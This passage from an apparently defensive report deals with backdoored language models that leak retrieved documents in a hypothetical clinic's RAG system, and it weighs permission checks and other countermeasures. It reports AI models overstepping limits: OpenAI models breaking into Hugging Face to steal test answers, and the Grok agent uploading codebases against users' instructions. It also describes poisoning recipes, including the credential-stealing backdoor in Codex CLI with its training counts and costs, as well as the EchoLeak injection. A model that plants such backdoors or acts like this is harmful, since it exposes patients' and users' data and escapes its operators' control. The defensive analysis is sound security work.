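The defender needs to know the backdoor's behaviour, though not its trigger. Training away a dummy backdoor that made the model insult people did not reliably remove one that made it comply with harmful requests. This suits the clinic fairly well, because it knows that the behaviour it fears is copying retrieved documents. It could plant its own copying backdoor using stand-in documents and then train it away. It is much less clear whether this would also remove a backdoor that paraphrases or otherwise alters the documents. Chen and colleagues list dedicated removal methods among the defences they have not tested.

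### Low-rank fine-tuning

Some researchers have proposed preventing backdoors by limiting how much fine-tuning can change a model. Low-rank fine-tuning, the usual way to make an adapter, sets such a limit. Help Net Security's *A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples* reports that low-rank fine-tuning substantially lowered attack success in tests on text classification. The attacks in those tests left the training labels correct, and the defence depended on keeping the rank low. Zhao Shuai, the study's first author, says it has limited value as a general defence.

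The result doesn't apply to backdoors that copy documents verbatim. The ones Chen and colleagues trained were adapters, and they still leaked on most queries, although the poisoning rate may have been high. A clinic therefore can't assume that an adapter is safe just because it is small.

### Checking permissions before retrieval

Every removal method leaves some doubt about whether the backdoor is gone. Access control limits what the model can reveal even if the backdoor is fully intact.

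Let A(u) be the set of documents that user u may read. If the retriever searches only A(u), every document in the context belongs to that set:

D ⊆ A(u)

The model might then copy, paraphrase or encode D, but the user learns nothing from D that they weren't already allowed to read. The argument doesn't depend on the trigger or the model's training, so it would hold even if every detection and removal method had failed.

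Suppose a patient of the clinic adds the trigger to a question about blood thinners. With the check, the answer contains three of the patient's own 20 documents instead of letters about other people. Even if the patient sends the query 1,000 times, the answers can leak only those 20 documents.

The software has to apply the check outside the model. If the clinic fetches everyone's letters and tells the model in the system prompt to use only the current patient's, the other letters are already in the context and the backdoor can copy them. The user's identity also has to come from the login, since anyone can claim to be someone else in a query.

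It is better to filter out the documents a user may not read before ranking than afterwards. If the retriever picks the three closest documents from all 10,000 and the software then discards the forbidden ones, nothing leaks, but a patient who may read only 20 documents will often get no results.

Chen and colleagues say their evaluation doesn't cover access controls. An experiment couldn't add much to the logical argument, but it could show how often real permission systems go wrong. For example, the check would let through a letter filed under the wrong patient, or a request from an employee whose access the clinic forgot to withdraw.

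### Separate indexes and other ways to reduce the damage

A separate index for each patient adds a second layer of protection. A faulty filter on one shared index can expose all 10,000 documents, whereas a query sent to the wrong one of 500 indexes exposes at most one patient's 20 documents. However, staff questions about many patients would require searching many indexes, and the software that runs those searches would again need broad access.

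Fetching fewer documents slows bulk theft but does little to protect a single letter that an attacker can ask for by name.

Removing names and addresses before indexing makes a leaked letter less harmful but not anonymous. In a town of 20,000 people, about four residents would have a condition that affects one person in 5,000, and the patient's age and sex might be enough to identify one of them. The clinic's assistant also needs each letter to be linked to its patient. The clinic could store codes in place of names and have separate software put the names back into the answer, but that software would have to check permissions too, or it would restore the names in a leaked copy.

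Query limits apply to each account, so an attacker with ten accounts gets ten times the allowance. For staff, a limit on how many different patients they can look up may work better. If a receptionist normally deals with 40 patients a day and the system allows 60, someone with a stolen password would need at least nine days to reach all 500. The receptionist could still ask as many questions as necessary about the patients at the desk.

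### What access limits leave open

Permission checks protect documents that only some users may read, but they do much less for confidential material that everyone in an organisation can read. If all the clinic's staff can read its contracts and salary plans, a temporary employee can use the trigger to copy them in bulk. The employee could already open those files, so the backdoor mainly makes copying faster and perhaps harder to spot in the access logs.

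Some systems also answer from documents that their users aren't supposed to see in full. The clinic might let its assistant advise patients using internal triage rules that it doesn't want to publish. The system would then be allowed to fetch documents outside A(u) for a patient, and a copying backdoor would disclose them. The clinic would have to write a version of the rules that patients may read, or rely on output filters.

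A permission check also can't stop a doctor's own agent from sending patient files to an outside server, because the doctor is entitled to read them. Preventing that leak depends on restricting the agent's outgoing requests. Judging whether a request looks suspicious is unreliable. Pallakonda and colleagues note that two guardrail products, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, failed to stop the backdoor that hides stored memory in ordinary-looking retrieval calls. The network can instead block every request to an address that isn't on an approved list, however ordinary the request looks. This protects the files only if the attacker can't receive data through any approved address. If the list included a public email service, the agent could email the files to the attacker.

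## What has been observed outside the laboratory

As of November 2026, there seems to be no public report of a deployed RAG system that leaked documents because someone had trained a backdoor into its model.

Companies that monitor attacks give only indirect evidence about whether attackers use backdoors that leak retrieved documents. Microsoft built a backdoor called Lazarus by editing fewer than ten rarely active neurons. It has not seen attackers use this technique, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), but that statement does not cover other backdoors. *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, from the cloud security company Wiz, groups the attacks Wiz observed into three patterns. Attackers broke in through internet-facing servers that connect models to tools, tried prompt injection on agents, and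 used tools adapted to AI systems once inside. None of the patterns involves backdoored models, but a company that watches servers and networks might not notice one.

How much the lack of reports proves depends on how often someone would discover such a leak and publish it. If n systems have leaked this way, and each leak independently has a probability r of becoming public, the chance of no reports at all is

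(1 − r)ⁿ

If each leaking system had a 1% chance of being reported, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no reports from 100 such systems and a 5% chance of seeing none from 300. Nobody knows the real reporting rate, but it may well be low, because a backdoor shows no sign until it is triggered and even then may leave only a few strange answers in a log. Chen and colleagues trained models to output the documents in an encoded form, and three detection methods lowered that attack's success rate by at most ten percentage points. An operator who did notice a leak might blame a stolen password or prompt injection.

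The lack of reports is better evidence against widespread use of these backdoors than against a few targeted attacks. If a popular model copied out its context whenever a certain word appeared, one of its many users would probably have noticed by now.

### Leaks from real products without a backdoor

The closest real case involving retrieval is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. Copilot answers questions using the emails and files a user can access. An attacker could send the user an email containing hidden instructions. If Copilot later retrieved that email to answer a question, the instructions could make it put private text from its context into a web address, which the user's browser would request without the user clicking on anything.

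EchoLeak was a vulnerability in a real product, but Microsoft said no customers had been affected and fixed the flaw on its own servers. The attack resembles *Phantom* because the instructions were in a retrieved document and the model was unmodified. A backdoor in a downloaded model would be harder to fix, since the supplier can't change the copies that operators have already installed.

Agents have leaked personal details in a similar way. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes how Ayush Paul used a fake security check to get a Claude agent to reveal its owner's name by clicking a series of alphabetical links. He also obtained the owner's employer and home town. Anthropic responded by preventing the agent from following links on external pages. This was a researcher's test, but it shows that an agent can send out private text one letter at a time through ordinary page visits.

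In another case, Hackaday reports that the Grok coding agent uploaded users' whole codebases to xAI, its provider. The uploads included edit histories, which can contain passwords that developers had since deleted. The agent uploaded files even after users told it not to. There was no trigger, and a software setting stops the uploads, so ordinary program code probably caused them rather than anything the model had learned.

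Attackers have also hidden data-stealing code in useful software. Eriksen, writing for the security company Aikido, found that a remote interface for OpenAI's Codex coding tool had been sending users' login tokens to an attacker for about a month. The package had 27,000 weekly downloads, and the harmful code was in the published version but not in the public source code. The supplier's strategy was much like publishing a helpful model with a hidden backdoor, except that an investigator can read program code to see what it does, which isn't possible with model weights.

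### The Dragos test with planted credentials

Dragos, a cybersecurity company, ran the largest field test of where private prompts end up. From July to November 2026, it sent nearly two million prompts to AI providers. Each prompt contained unique fake passwords, keys or web addresses that no legitimate system would use, so any attempt to use one meant someone had seen the prompt.

Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that data from at least three providers was exposed. In the most serious case, attackers stole about 200 fake keys for Amazon's cloud service. They tested some within hours and then used them for tens of thousands of requests. Companies that resell access to models could also use standard logging features to read and keep customers' prompts. Some providers appeared to ignore privacy settings. One planted link turned up in an internal company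 chat in China.

The prompts leaked from the companies that handled them, so using a model without a backdoor would not have protected them. The findings matter for RAG because the retrieved documents are part of the prompt. If the clinic uses a hosted model, every company between the clinic and the model may be able to read the patient letters that the retriever selects.

The report doesn't give the share of prompts that leaked, and we can't calculate it from two million prompts and a couple of hundred stolen keys. This is because a stolen key leaves no trace unless someone uses it, and attackers may have copied many prompts without trying the keys.

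The clinic could use the same method to watch for a copying backdoor by putting fake credentials in a few of its database documents. If someone tried to use one, the clinic would know that the document had leaked, but not whether the cause was a backdoor, a provider or a dishonest employee. The method would miss an attacker who only wanted medical records and ignored the credentials.

### A backdoored model in a real coding tool

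On October 6, 2026, the security company ProjectDiscovery published *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, a demonstration in which a backdoored model stole credentials through a widely used coding tool. The researchers fine-tuned an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, and connected it to OpenAI's Codex CLI, which can run with models from other suppliers. When a request contained the trigger, the model issued a command that downloaded and ran a program, which sent the project's stored credentials to a server the researchers controlled.

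The training set had 500 clean examples and 125 poisoned ones. Training took about two and a half hours on one rented graphics processor and cost about $8. The whole project cost under $50. The backdoor activated on all 50 test requests with the trigger, and the model behaved correctly on all 50 without it.

Fifty requests are too few to show that the backdoor stays hidden in daily use. A model that misfired on 1% of ordinary requests would still pass such a test about 60% of the time. A developer who sent it hundreds of requests a week would probably set off the backdoor by accident and might notice the strange command.

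The researchers also trained a smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters. With 15 poisoned examples out of 1,500, its backdoor activated on 75% to 98% of triggered requests, depending on the random seed. With 75, the rate was 99% to 100%. ProjectDiscovery argues that such small numbers of poisoned examples fit the finding that the number needed stays roughly constant as models grow. But the 7B model's training set contained more than eight times as many poisoned examples as the smallest successful set, and its task involved eleven tools instead of two, so the comparison can't separate the effect of model size from that of a harder task.

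This was a demonstration, not an incident, because the researchers made the model, supplied the trigger and received the credentials. The backdoor was in the Qwen model, so the demonstration doesn't reveal a flaw in OpenAI's models. As with the credential upload in the experiments on agents, the model only had to learn a fixed command, which is easier than copying new documents. But the demonstration shows that someone with little money can make a backdoor that works inside an unmodified commercial tool.

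Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* describes a backdoor that comes somewhat closer to leaking documents. Its modified Qwen model sends out passwords and the session transcript, which could include retrieved documents. The trigger is an ordinary office request that a user could easily type without knowing its effect.

Other demonstrations produce insecure code instead of leaks. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports that Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer, poisoned a model with only ten examples, in about an hour and for less than $100. As with the earlier figures for gibberish and classification, ten examples may not be enough to make a model copy retrieved documents. Mada's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* reports that altering a model to insert malicious code into particular codebases was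 simple and reliable. He worked with five open-weight models with different architectures.

### Harmful files and altered models on sharing sites

Attackers have uploaded malicious models to public sites, but the known cases mostly involve harmful program code. In February 2024, the security company JFrog reported about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Some file formats let a model file contain code that runs as soon as the file is loaded. A newer format called safetensors prevents this by storing only numbers and a description of how they are arranged. It doesn't prevent a backdoor that makes a model copy out retrieved documents, because that kind of backdoor consists entirely of numbers.

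Models with altered behaviour have also appeared on Hugging Face, but the best-known examples are demonstrations. In 2023, Mithril Security uploaded PoisonGPT, an open model edited to state a false fact, under a name that resembled the original developer's. The company did this to illustrate the risk and announced what it had done. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* presents BadSeek, a version of a Qwen coding model that is openly described as backdoored.

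Many people use models that strangers have modified. Alice, an AI safety company, claims that sharing sites host thousands of models altered to stop them refusing harmful requests, with millions of downloads in total. Alice sells protection against such risks, and removing refusals isn't the same as planting a backdoor, but the downloads suggest that an attacker wouldn't need to persuade people to try unfamiliar weights.

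A break-in at a model-sharing site could also compromise models from honest suppliers. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's internal network during a security test and carried out about 17,600 actions over two and a half days. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* (2026), Hugging Face concluded that they were trying to steal test answers. The article doesn't mention changes to hosted models, but an intruder with enough access might replace a model file without changing its name or description.

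### What a hash or signature proves

Operators get modified models in several ways. Vaughan (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics*, lists a public site, a company's internal collection and a colleague's saved copy as possible sources for a model in Codex CLI. An operator may also hire a company to fine-tune a model or download an adapter. Wiz reports that 63% of cloud environments run self-hosted models, but the figure doesn't measure how many of those models come from unvetted suppliers or answer from private documents.

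Suppliers can publish a hash, a short code computed from a file. If the clinic computes the hash of its downloaded copy and gets the same result, the copy is almost certainly identical to the supplier's file. A digital signature goes further by showing that someone with the supplier's private key approved that file. Neither says anything about how the supplier trained the model:

| What happened to the model | Hash or signature check | Comparison with the base model's weights |
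|---|---|---|
| Someone changed the file after the supplier signed it | Fails | Can show the change |
| The supplier planted a backdoor during fine-tuning | Passes | Shows changes, but fine-tuning always causes some |
| An attacker changed the model before an honest supplier signed it | Passes | May show an unusual change |
| The base model was already poisoned | Passes | Shows nothing wrong |

The hash has to come from somewhere the attacker can't edit. If an intruder can replace both the model and the hash published next to it, the check will still pass. The original hash also can't verify a model after someone converts it to a smaller format or merges an adapter into it, because the new file has a different hash even if nobody tampered with the model.

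In the coding-tool demonstration, whoever controls the web address in the model's command can replace the program stored there. The harmful behaviour could therefore change months later without any change to the model file, its hash or its signature.

Microsoft recommends comparing each model with its stated base model. Help Net Security explains that fine-tuning normally changes the weights broadly, whereas implanted neurons appear as large changes in a few places. The comparison should therefore help against edits like Lazarus. It is less promising for a copying backdoor, because the supplier teaches the copying and the ordinary task in the same fine-tuning run, and both change the weights broadly.

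Microsoft also suggests having advanced AI agents inspect the weights. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam objects that Microsoft gave no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs. He also points out that catching experimental edits doesn't show the method would catch an attacker who designed edits to evade it.

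A supplier could provide stronger evidence by publishing its training data and code, so that others could search the data for poison and repeat the training. Few suppliers of specialised models do this, and data such as patient conversations may be too private to publish.

### How NIST and OWASP classify the risk

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the latest edition of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in March 2025. For generative AI, the taxonomy separates supply-chain attacks, which include poisoned data and poisoned models, from attacks through prompts. It classifies instructions hidden in retrieved documents as indirect prompt injection, so EchoLeak belongs in that category. A copying backdoor enters through the supply chain but causes the kind of privacy breach that the taxonomy also describes for prompt attacks.

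OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, divides the risk among several categories in the 2025 edition of its top ten for language-model applications. LLM03 covers the supply chain, including third-party models and adapters, and here OWASP warns that published models come with no strong guarantee of their origin. LLM04 covers poisoned data and models, including backdoors. LLM08 covers weaknesses in retrieval, such as missing access controls and leaks between users who share a database.

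These lists show that security specialists take the components of the attack seriously, but they don't record how often the attack happens. Putting the components in separate categories can also make it harder to see how they connect. At the clinic, one team might check the model's supplier under LLM03 and another might check the database under LLM08, without either testing whether the model copies out documents that a user isn't allowed to read.
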